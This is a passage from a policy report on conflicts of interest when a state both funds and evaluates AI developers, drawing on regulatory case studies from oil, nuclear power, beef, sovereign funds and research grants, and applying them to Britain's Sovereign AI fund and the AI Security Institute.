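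All of these are reasons to withhold the tasks, the prompts and any working attack, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the conclusion that a particular version of a model can do a particular dangerous thing, with a stated degree of confidence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian ministry ISED, takes roughly this approach, advising evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test but to report the set-up, the uncertainty and the general method.

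The Kimi K3 report shows that the results of a simulated attack can be published without telling an attacker how to carry out any step. It says that the model completed the attack once in ten attempts and that the network had no active defenders, so readers can judge how far the result applies to real companies.

Publishing a conclusion can be dangerous. If a model that anyone can download gives reliable help with a biological weapon, attackers can learn from a public report which model to get, and the developer can't recall the copies. There is a good case for delaying publication then, and also when a developer needs a few weeks to repair a fault. The case weakens with time, because attackers can try the models themselves, while the people who need to defend against them may never learn of the danger. A justified delay should therefore have an end date, and the evaluator should be able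 to announce that it is withholding something.

Withholding results for security reasons makes the public record too reassuring, even when officials act in good faith. Adverse findings contain the most sensitive details, so a careful security official will block them more often than clean reports. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* disclosed that the institute had tested more than 30 models in two years and had shared the results mainly with the government and AI companies. Readers therefore could not assume that the published results were typical. An evaluator can reduce this problem by committing in advance to publish a short conclusion for every model, in the same form whether the result is good or bad.

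It also matters who decides whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. If that official is also responsible for the state's shares in the developer, an outsider can't tell whether a report was withheld because it would help attackers or because it would lower the share price.

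## When one government promoted and policed the same industry

Governments have sometimes made a single ministry or agency responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe. Three of these arrangements ended in disasters and large public inquiries: offshore drilling in the United States, nuclear power in Japan and beef farming in Britain. The conflict of interest in each case came mainly from the government's desire for revenue, a secure energy supply or prosperous farmers, rather than from shares in the companies. These cases are relevant to AI because a minister who oversees both a state fund and an AI evaluator is likewise responsible for both an industry's success and its safety.

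### Offshore oil in the United States

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, when the administration wanted to regulate industry less and import less oil. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected royalties, which on offshore leases ranged from an eighth to just under a fifth of the oil's value.

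On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find out why. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the companies working on the well. It also blamed the government, which had let its oversight fall behind as drilling moved into deeper water. The commission wanted regulators to have political autonomy and technical expertise, and recommended a new independent agency for safety and environmental review.

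The agency needed both more autonomy and more expertise, which solve different problems. The staff who collected royalties did not approve wells. They worked mainly in Colorado, in a separate programme from offshore operations, and the heads of both programmes reported to the agency's director. But the offshore programme handled both leasing and safety, so an official who held up a well for safety reasons was slowing down the programme's other work.

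The evidence of weak expertise and small budgets is at least as strong. The agency's inflation-adjusted budget reached its lowest point in the mid-1990s, just as companies were moving into deep water. By 2010 the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Reports written for the agency contained repeated warnings about blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, but the agency introduced few new safety standards.

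Some staff were also too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that employees who sold the government's oil had accepted gifts from oil companies, and in 2010 the same office reported similar conduct among safety inspectors in Louisiana.

The commission could not work out how much each of these problems contributed. It had about six months and no power to compel evidence, and other investigators were still examining the blowout preventer when it reported. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts more weight on politics. He links the decision to break up the agency, a month into the spill, to public and political attitudes about balancing oil production, tax revenue and the environment. If voters and Congress had wanted cheap oil more than safe wells, a separate safety agency would have faced much of the same pressure.

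### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Parliament appointed a commission under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the agency had not made TEPCO fix this.

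Kurokawa's team had better evidence about a regulator than the American commission did. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and could use parliament's powers to compel evidence, so it could establish what the regulator knew and when. But it could not show that an agency outside the economy ministry would have acted on the warning.

There is some reason to doubt that moving the safety agency out of the economy ministry would have made it stricter, because Japan already had a second safety body outside the ministry that was no more demanding. The Nuclear Safety Commission answered to the prime minister's office and checked the agency's reviews. In its 1990 guidance, the commission told designers that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, which is what happened at Fukushima.

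Weak expertise explains part of this. Officials at the agency moved to new posts every few years, while TEPCO's engineers spent their careers on reactors, so the regulator depended on the company to explain the risks. A later independent review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and a pass supposedly guarantees that the plant is safe. The review contrasts this with American nuclear rules, which set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company decide how to meet it. An AI evaluator could slip into the homework style even without a conflict of interest, by running the same fixed tests on every model and treating a pass as proof of safety.

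According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency told Japan within months of the accident to keep its regulator independent and its roles clear "in all circumstances". The Japanese government drew up a plan to move nuclear regulation from the economy ministry to the environment ministry. The plan also called for a different organisational culture and better-trained experts, so the government did not expect the move to be enough. Kurokawa's commission also warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not solve the problem. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012.

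### Cattle disease in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food promoted farming and the food industry and was supposed to protect consumers. In 1986 government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). For the next decade ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal human form of the disease from cattle. The human form has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

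The judge Lord Phillips led a two-year inquiry into what the government had done up to that announcement. The trade news site Just Food reports that he criticised ministers and officials for not being open with the public about the possible danger to people. He also found that the government lost time in the early years of the disease because it was slow to appoint expert committees.

However, Phillips largely cleared the ministry over its double role. He concluded that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers. Officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. They feared causing a panic, so they reassured the public more than the evidence justified.

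Not everyone accepted this. A New Statesman article written shortly before the report came out blamed the ministry instead. It argued that the ministry hardly considered consumers' interests in practice and that the scientists on its expert committees had ties to industry.

Both accounts could be right. Officials who are responsible for the beef trade and believe that beef is safe have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Phillips could catch lies by reading their memos and questioning them, but those methods could not easily show whether the same people would have had doubts sooner if they had worked for the health ministry. This is probably the most useful of the three cases for judging AI evaluators, because the officials were honest and nobody ordered them to suppress anything, yet the public still got misleading advice.

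To remedy this, the government created the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. The agency answers to Parliament through health ministers. It has a legal right to publish its advice to government, and few AI evaluators have such a clear right to publish.

### Publicly owned power plants and water utilities

These three cases come from inquiries, which are held after disasters. A ministry that promoted and policed an industry for thirty years without an accident would not have had an inquiry, so the cases can't show how often a double role does harm. Comparing many public and private organisations that have to follow the same rules is a better way to find out.

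*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) studied two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it used official records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities.

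They chose these industries because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. Their statistical models adjusted for other differences, including a facility's size, its past violations and the income, poverty and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. They also adjusted for differences between states and years. The table gives their estimates for a typical facility.

| What they compared | Public facilities, compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
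|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals with serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities' failures to test or report properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
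| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly strong, although some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. The 9% difference in air violations, for example, is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every type of large facility, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the variety of facilities in the wider group.

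The evidence of lenient punishment is weaker, because only the result for fines is clear. A gap as large as the one in the water data would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result counts too, since their data covered nearly every utility of that size, but chance affects which violations get punished even when the data are complete.

In 2008 Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance among American water systems. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 analysis itself contains several differences between public and private systems, and that its results broadly agree with theirs once the methods are taken into account. In 2018 Maura Allaire, Haowei Wu and Upmanu Lall found that private ownership was associated with better compliance across about 17,900 American water systems between 1982 and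 2015. Their study supports Konisky and Teodoro on violations, but it did not settle whether regulators punish public utilities less.

Konisky and Teodoro explain both patterns by arguing that a manager obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the likely punishment. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the head of a city water utility has to persuade politicians to raise prices. The city utility is also less likely to lose customers over a violation.

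Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public bodies. If a regulator fines a city utility, the people it is trying to protect end up paying, and it can hardly close the only water supply in town. It may also see the utility's managers as fellow public servants, or depend on the services they provide. Public bodies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost several legal and administrative fights over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

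Few of these public facilities belonged to the governments that regulated them. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state officials enforced the rules. So the study mostly shows that regulators were lenient with facilities owned by another government. They might be even more lenient with facilities owned by their own, but only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal, too few to test this well.

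The results also don't justify privatising all public facilities, although Konisky and Teodoro mention privatisation as one of several reforms. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private companies avoid, and the statistical adjustments may not fully account for how much harder that makes compliance.

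### Whether separation worked

Japan provides the best evidence that separation can work, partly because its new Nuclear Regulation Authority regulates a company that its own government controls. The state became TEPCO's majority owner when it rescued the company in 2012, a conflict the reformers had not planned. It is a much larger ownership conflict than any in AI today.

In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures, and it lifted the ban only in December 2023. TEPCO had estimated that restarting one reactor there would improve its finances by roughly 100 billion yen a year, so the ban was very expensive for the state as a shareholder. In 2024 the authority rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at another company's plant in Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

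Advisers quoted by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, described the authority's reviews as careful and thorough and stressed the need to keep the authority independent. But the separation is not complete. In 2022 it emerged that the authority's staff had privately discussed longer operating lives for reactors with economy ministry officials before its commissioners took up the subject.

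The authority differs from its predecessor in several ways, so it is hard to credit the new structure alone. Its commissioners have their own legal powers, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The Fukushima accident also changed what the Japanese public would tolerate, so a regulator had far more to fear from approving an unsafe plant than it would have had before.

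The American results are more disappointing. The Interior Department divided the old agency's work among three offices, for leasing, safety and revenue. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had wanted an independent agency, but the new leasing and safety bureaus both reported to the same assistant secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Three years later the Trump administration relaxed some of the drilling rules adopted after the disaster. The Gulf has not had another spill on that scale, but such spills are so rare that this is little evidence that the new structure works.

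In Britain, the Food Standards Agency was soon giving the independent and straightforward advice that the public had lacked during the BSE crisis, according to Just Food. But the agriculture ministry remained responsible for animal disease, and in 2001 it faced a huge outbreak of foot and mouth disease. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the three members of the Phillips inquiry, said that those in charge of the response had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. Just Food quotes his fear that the 16-volume report, which cost £26 million, would become a "doorstop". In 2010 a new government also reduced the agency's role, moving nutrition policy and some food labelling in England back to ministries.

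Separation therefore seems to help most when the new body has its own powers, expertise and staff. Moving officials to another building or another branch of the same ministry leaves most of the old pressures in place.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

An AI evaluator usually can't fine a developer or take a model off the market, so it can't be lenient in the way an environmental regulator can. Its influence comes from what it publishes. The BSE case is the closest match, since much of the harm came from what officials told the public. The finding about fines matters more for countries such as China, where officials can block a chatbot's public release.

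Some of the reasons Konisky and Teodoro give for leniency weaken as the state's stake gets smaller. If a government owns 5% of a developer, private shareholders bear nearly all the financial losses from a bad report. The developer's managers are not public servants, and they can raise money from investors without asking a legislature. A small state stake should therefore make little difference to how carefully the developer follows safety rules.

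A government can have other reasons to protect a developer, even without owning a stake. A government whose army or tax office depends on one developer's models may hesitate to damage that developer, just as a regulator hesitates to close the only water utility in town. A national champion can also have allies in parliament.

Regulators' reliance on companies for expertise may be a bigger problem in AI than it was in these industries. TEPCO's reactors were decades old when the tsunami came, and the regulator still relied on the company to explain the risks. An AI evaluator has to understand a model that may be only a few weeks old, and most of the people who know it well work for the developer. Higher salaries for evaluators and better access to models might reduce this reliance, but moving the evaluator to a different ministry would not.

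## When public investment funds paid for research or ethical review

No state investment fund outside Britain is known to pay for AI testing, so the closest precedents come from other kinds of research and review. Norway has a Council on Ethics that reviews the companies its sovereign wealth fund invests in. Australia pays for medical research with the returns on a state fund. A cancer institute in Texas gave public money to scientists and start-up companies. The London School of Economics (LSE) took money from a charity run by the son of Libya's ruler. Only the Norwegian and Australian cases involve a state investment fund directly, and they are the most useful for judging AI evaluators.

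### Norway's Council on Ethics

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the country's oil fund, which holds shares in more than 7,000 companies. The Council on Ethics looks for companies among them that make certain products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, or are involved in serious wrongdoing, such as forced labour or corruption. The finance ministry appoints the council's five members.

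Until November 2025, the council's staff searched news reports and databases for signs of trouble, picked the most serious cases and asked the companies for information. If the council was likely to recommend action over a company's conduct, it sent the company a draft, which the company could comment on but not block. The council then advised the bank's executive board either to exclude the company, which meant selling the shares, or to put it under observation, usually for four years. The board made the decision, and both the decision and the advice were public.

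The bank usually followed the council's recommendations. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the bank excluded 88 companies and put 16 under observation on the council's advice in those years. In seven other cases, the council recommended exclusion, but the bank only put the company under observation. In another ten, the bank pressed the company for changes as a shareholder, an option the council was not allowed to recommend.

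The bank therefore followed the advice in 104 of these 121 cases, or about 86%, and did something milder in the rest. The figure would be lower if there was other advice on which the bank took no action. The figure also overstates the council's influence in difficult cases, because many exclusions were almost automatic. For example, the rules required the fund to exclude every company that made certain weapons, while excluding a company for bad conduct was optional.

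### The suspension of 2025

In August 2025 the bank followed the council's advice and excluded Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used in Gaza. The American government reacted angrily. On 4 November Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the fund's ethical rules, as Bloomberg reported in *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Three days later the finance ministry introduced interim rules that stopped the council from recommending exclusion or observation and the bank from imposing either.

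Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, explained that he feared the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for other companies that do business with Israel, and that the fund might have to sell technology shares worth up to $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) names the companies as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and the other two are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. Norway therefore took away its ethical reviewer's main power partly to keep its shares in companies that build or fund several leading AI models.

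These shares were worth about $230 billion, or about 11% of a $2.1 trillion fund. If the fund had sold them, it would have received roughly the market price and invested the money elsewhere, but it would have missed any later rise in some of its most profitable holdings.

The government had a reasonable case. Stoltenberg argued that without the world's largest companies, the fund would no longer be a broad index fund, one that owns a little of almost everything, and that this could increase its risk or reduce its returns. He also thought the rules worked too slowly for a war in which conditions change quickly. European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* quotes the investment researcher Felix Goltz, who agreed that Norway had found "a major problem" with excluding companies, because a few shares may produce most of a market's gains.

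The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) says that long supply chains, and technology with both civilian and military uses, make it harder to decide whether a company has contributed to wrongdoing. In a later white paper, the government warned that foreigners might mistake the fund's decisions for Norwegian foreign policy.

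Cecilie Hellestveit, a council member, resigned in protest, saying that the technology shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). Others objected to the speed of the decision. ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by campaigners against nuclear weapons, notes that the governing Labour Party presented the proposal on the day of the vote, without a hearing or the usual committee stage.

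The old rules partly support Hellestveit. The council could only advise, and the bank's board had chosen a milder response 17 times, so the board could have kept the Microsoft shares whatever the council recommended. But it would have had to reject published advice that detailed what Microsoft had done. The government may have wanted to avoid that embarrassment as much as the sale.

The interim rules did remove the embarrassment. The council still studies companies and intends to use the same threshold, but it now sends its warnings to the bank as confidential risk assessments. It still publishes recommendations to lift an exclusion or end an observation, so the public can learn that the council thinks a company has improved, but not that it has found a new offender. An AI evaluator would mislead readers in the same way if it published its favorable findings and sent the adverse ones privately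 to the state's fund managers.

This is the best-documented case of a state restricting a reviewer to protect its own investments. The minister gave that reason himself, so nobody has to infer it from a shareholding. The case has limited relevance to AI evaluators, though. The council's advice could lead directly to a sale, which an AI test result cannot. Nobody is known to have changed the council's findings, and Parliament acted openly, by a large majority.

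The suspension did not stop Norway's fund from getting its perfect score from Global SWF eight months later.

### What the 2026 review proposed

A nine-member government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of the central bank, reviewed the fund's ethical rules and reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the council stay professionally independent and keep assessing companies, but stop recommending what to do about them. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the business school where one committee member teaches, the bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed.

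The committee wants the bank to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why. But Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, reports that the council's advice to the bank would stay secret. If so, outsiders would never learn when the bank had kept a company that the council judged dangerous. They also could not repeat the calculation above to find out how often the bank follows the council's advice.

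According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the committee would sometimes let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones. The old system kept ethical assessments separate from financial ones. Weighing the two is not improper in itself, since somebody has to decide how much an ethical rule may cost. But if the bank weighs them internally and the advice is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the council found little wrong or the bank considered the shares too valuable to sell.

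Much of the public argument was about another proposal, to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left attacked the committee's report, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the idea of giving the bank more freedom. A criticism from Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times applies more directly to AI evaluators. Tollersrud reports that Sandbu thinks weakening the council invites domestic and foreign political interests to put more pressure on the Norwegian authorities.

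The committee's report is not binding. *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026) reports that Gjedrem wants the suspension to end, but that Stoltenberg said the government would decide only after a public consultation. Parliament may still change the plan, and it has protected the council before. When an earlier government wanted to abolish the council and move its work into the central bank, the whole finance committee favoured keeping it separate, according to Norway's News in English.

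### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

Australia set up its Medical Research Future Fund in 2015. The fund holds about A$20 billion, and the government currently spends A$650 million a year from its investment returns on medical research.

Different people invest this money and choose the research. The Future Fund Board, which also manages other national savings, invests the capital and sets the maximum the government may spend each year. An advisory board of experts draws up a strategy and a list of priorities. The health minister considers that list when deciding what to fund, and the health department and other agencies run the grant competitions.

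The law also limits how much of a company the fund can own. The original act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2015) bars the board from triggering Australia's takeover rules, which generally apply once an investor holds more than 20% of the voting shares. The fund is therefore unlikely to control a listed drug company whose products its grants might test.

Researchers complained about the minister's part of the system. Ryan Davis, president of the Australian Society for Medical Research, said many members were critical of how the government ran the fund, and there were calls for more independent funding decisions, according to Research Professional News' *All aspects of Medical Research Future Fund’s operations to be reviewed*. One worry was that the government could award some grants without open competition. A minister with that power can reward a favoured institution, and an institution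 that hopes for such a grant has a reason not to criticise the minister.

In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office examined the fund and found the Department of Health's management "largely effective", with clear roles for the bodies involved, but asked for more transparency (*Department of Health’s Management of Financial Assistance*). The department promised to report more usefully to parliament, manage risks better and coordinate its priorities with the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's older medical research funder (Research Professional News' *Audit of Australian fund calls for greater transparency*).

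The argument about open competition continued after the audit. *FOI 4315*, a freedom-of-information release from the Australian Department of Health, contains advice to the minister on "contestability and transparency" in the fund's grants. The government also consulted on bringing the fund and the research council closer together, and timed a legally required review of the fund so that reviewers could consider the results.

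Australia's record is fairly good. There is no known case of the fund's shareholdings influencing a grant, although a portfolio of that size presumably includes companies that medical research could harm. The separation between investors and grant-makers probably helps, but it doesn't limit the minister's influence. An auditor who checks whether officials followed the rules can't easily tell whether researchers avoided subjects the minister disliked.

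### The Texas cancer institute

In 2007 Texas voters approved $3 billion in state borrowing for cancer research and prevention, and the state created the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) to spend it. CPRIT made grants to universities and also gave money to young companies in return for a share of their later revenue. So although it is not an investment fund, it had some of the same mixed aims as a strategic fund.

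Outside scientists were supposed to judge the quality of the research, while business experts judged whether a company was likely to succeed. In March 2012 CPRIT approved about $20 million, without a scientific review, for a business incubator run by the MD Anderson Cancer Center and Rice University in Houston. CPRIT's managers had treated the incubator as a commercial project and thought a business review was enough.

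Alfred Gilman, a Nobel laureate and CPRIT's chief scientific officer, disagreed and announced his resignation in May. Phillip Sharp, the Nobel laureate who led the scientific reviewers, resigned that autumn along with many of them.

In November, CPRIT disclosed that it had awarded $11 million to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas start-up, without a scientific or business review. The executive director resigned, and in December the state's political leaders halted new grants. In January, the state auditor identified three awards, totalling about $56 million, that CPRIT had approved without proper review. The Peloton award led prosecutors to charge the official who had run the commercial programme, but a jury acquitted him in 2014.

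A 2013 Texas law replaced CPRIT's governing committee and required a compliance officer to confirm that each proposed award had gone through the full review. It also stopped a private foundation from supplementing senior officials' salaries with donors' money. Grants resumed later that year, and in 2019 voters approved another $3 billion.

Peloton became one of CPRIT's great successes. Merck bought it in 2019 for more than $1 billion, and American regulators approved its cancer drug two years later. An award made without any checks can still pay off, so a fund that judges itself by its returns might conclude that the checks were unnecessary. The danger is greater for AI evaluators, because a poor choice of tests may produce only a reassuring report, with no failed company to reveal the mistake.

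The Texan case also shows how a grant can miss scientific scrutiny when it is labeled commercial. If a strategic fund treats a grant to an AI evaluator as a business investment, its staff may ask whether the evaluator has customers but not whether its tests work.

### Libyan money at the London School of Economics

The London School of Economics awarded a doctorate to Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, in 2008. In 2009 it accepted a £1.5 million gift for research on North Africa, payable over five years, from a charity he chaired. The school had received £300,000 of it by February 2011, when Libyans rose against the regime and Saif al-Islam defended his father on television.

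Howard Davies, the LSE's director, resigned in March. He had advised the school that it could reasonably accept the gift, and had also advised Libya's sovereign wealth fund.

The school asked Lord Woolf, a former head of the English judiciary, to investigate. In its report that November, the Woolf Inquiry criticised the LSE for not properly checking where the gift came from. The charity's money appeared to have come from private companies that may have wanted the regime's favour. Woolf recommended a code of ethics for the whole school and better scrutiny of donors.

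Fred Halliday, one of the school's leading specialists on the Middle East, wrote to its governing council in 2009 to warn against taking the money. The council heard his objections but accepted the gift.

Nobody showed that the charity had altered any research at the LSE. The school's reputation suffered, which hurt academics with no connection to Libya as well as those with one. An AI evaluator would be more vulnerable than a university, because it has fewer other activities and depends on strangers trusting its results. A gift from a foreign state fund also ties the recipient's reputation to that state's conduct for years afterwards.

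### A Danish foundation with a good record

The cases above, like the inquiries into oil, nuclear power and beef, mostly drew attention because something went wrong. The Danish National Research Foundation is a useful contrast. Denmark's parliament created it in 1991 with DKK 2 billion of public capital and added DKK 3 billion in 2008. The foundation invests this capital and uses it to pay for basic research.

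The foundation mainly funds research centres, which can receive money for up to ten years. International reviewers assess the proposals and the foundation's board decides which to fund, so a minister does not have to approve each project. A panel of foreign experts reviewed the foundation favourably in 2013.

This record shows that a state can endow research and then leave the researchers alone, but it is weaker evidence that a state wouldn't interfere with an AI evaluator. Basic research in physics or archaeology rarely threatens the value of anything the government owns, so Danish ministers have had little reason to interfere.

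### How the four cases compare

| Case | Who chose the work | Who could stop it | How the problem became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | The Council on Ethics picked the companies to study | Parliament and the finance ministry | The minister announced it, and a council member resigned |
| Australia | Experts set priorities, and the health minister decided what to fund | The health minister | Researchers complained, and the national auditor investigated |
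| Texas | CPRIT's managers and governing committee, sometimes without the reviewers | CPRIT's governing committee and the state's leaders | Senior scientists resigned, and CPRIT then disclosed the Peloton award |
| LSE | The school's academics | The school's council, or the donor by ending payments | The Libyan uprising drew attention to the gift |

No investment manager is known to have pressured a researcher in any of the four cases. Politicians, senior managers or a governing body made the disputed decisions. Even in Norway, where the stated reason was the value of the shares, the pressure came from the finance minister and parliament rather than the bank. A barrier between a fund's investment staff and an evaluator would not have prevented any of these problems.

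The Norwegian council had the most control over what it studied, but this did not protect its right to publish. The LSE's academics also had a good deal of freedom in their research, but the gift still damaged them. So when a funder or evaluator cites scientific freedom, that alone does not prove independence.

People inside the institutions warned of problems in three of the cases. Hellestveit and Gilman resigned and explained why, and Halliday put his objections in writing. Gilman's resignation worked best, because dozens of respected reviewers could follow him and had other jobs. Many AI evaluators would find it harder to protest this way. A tester who has signed a developer's confidentiality agreement, or who works with classified results, can resign but may not be able to tell anyone what was wrong.

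## The checks applied to Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and AI Security Institute

Britain is the best place to apply all four checks, because its government both buys shares in AI start-ups and runs the AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading evaluators. So far the shares are a minor problem. The state's venture fund, Sovereign AI, makes small investments and has no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute faces stronger pressure from the ministers it works for and from the foreign developers whose models it needs.

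### What the fund owns

The fund opened on 16 April 2026 with a speech by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). Its home page, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, gives its size as £500 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* promised another £60 million, but a month later the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* put the Budget's addition at £140 million. The £140 million presumably includes the £60 million, since £500 million plus £140 million makes the £640 million that journalists now report.

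Sovereign AI is a strategic fund that backs British companies. Its chair, James Wise, said in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed* (2026) that its mandate is to invest on commercial terms in companies it considers national priorities. It usually invests between £1 million and £10 million. It also offers start-ups free time on government-funded supercomputers, quick visas for foreign staff, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million, so the state may commit more to a company than what it spends on shares.

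The table lists investments that the government or journalists have made public.

| Company | What it makes | What is known about the investment | Could the institute test its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | AI infrastructure | One of the fund's first two investments | Unlikely |
| Ineffable Intelligence | New kinds of learning algorithm | The state-owned British Business Bank also invested | Yes, if they become powerful enough |
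| Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Announced by May 2026 | Possibly, for biological risks |
| Fractile | AI chips | Part of a round of more than £500 million | No, it makes hardware |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for military AI | Part of a $70 million round | Possibly |
| CuspAI | AI for designing materials | Amount not public | Possibly, for chemical risks |
| Olix | AI chips | Amount not public | No, it makes hardware |

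Tech Monitor reported the Callosum deal, and Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) covers Ineffable and Isomorphic. The AI Security Institute is not known to have published an evaluation of a model from any of the seven companies.

Outsiders can't work out the fund's stakes in companies exactly, but they can make rough estimates from the companies' valuations. The technology department (DSIT) declined to give the amount invested in Ineffable in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, calling such figures commercially sensitive. If the fund put its usual maximum of £10 million into Fractile, which investors valued at more than £5 billion, it owns at most 0.2% of the company. The same sum would have bought about 3% of Agon.

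If an adverse finding took 4% off a £10 million stake, the fund would lose £400,000. If the finding destroyed the company, the fund would lose £10 million, or 1.6% of its £640 million. Venture investors expect some of their companies to fail, so even that would be an ordinary loss. The fund is also too small to own much of a leading developer. All of its money would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic at its May valuation.

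The state owns more than the Sovereign AI Fund's holdings alone. The British Business Bank invested alongside the fund in Ineffable and Fractile, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund did so in Agon. A check for ownership conflicts has to count the holdings of all three investors.

The closest link to a leading developer is Isomorphic Labs, which was created by Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company. But Isomorphic designs medicines, so its value would probably change little if one of Google's chatbots did badly on a test.

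### No known stake in a testing firm

One of the fund's five priority sectors is "Trust, Safety & Assurance", which covers companies that test and monitor AI systems. The fund is not known to have bought shares in such a company yet. Agon comes closest, as it builds simulations in which armed forces can try out AI systems, for example against drone attacks. But Agon also wants to train these systems, and it mainly tests whether they work in battle.

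A stake in an ordinary testing firm would give the fund an unusual conflict of interest. The fund's website promotes the testing sector under the slogan "Define the Standard" and mentions the institute as one of Britain's advantages. The Treasury is paying the institute to develop technical standards. If the fund held a stake in a firm that sold tests based on those standards, the state would profit when the institute chose standards that suited the firm. This is an inference, as nobody has announced such a deal.

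### One minister for both

Until July 2026 the fund and the institute both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That month Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department. Under *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The document does not mention the fund.

The fund seems to have moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which holds the fund's managing partner's declaration of interests. But the division of responsibility between that department and the Cabinet Office is unclear. The Cabinet Office announced the investment in Agon, and it issued *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), about Fractile, jointly with the business department and the British Business Bank.

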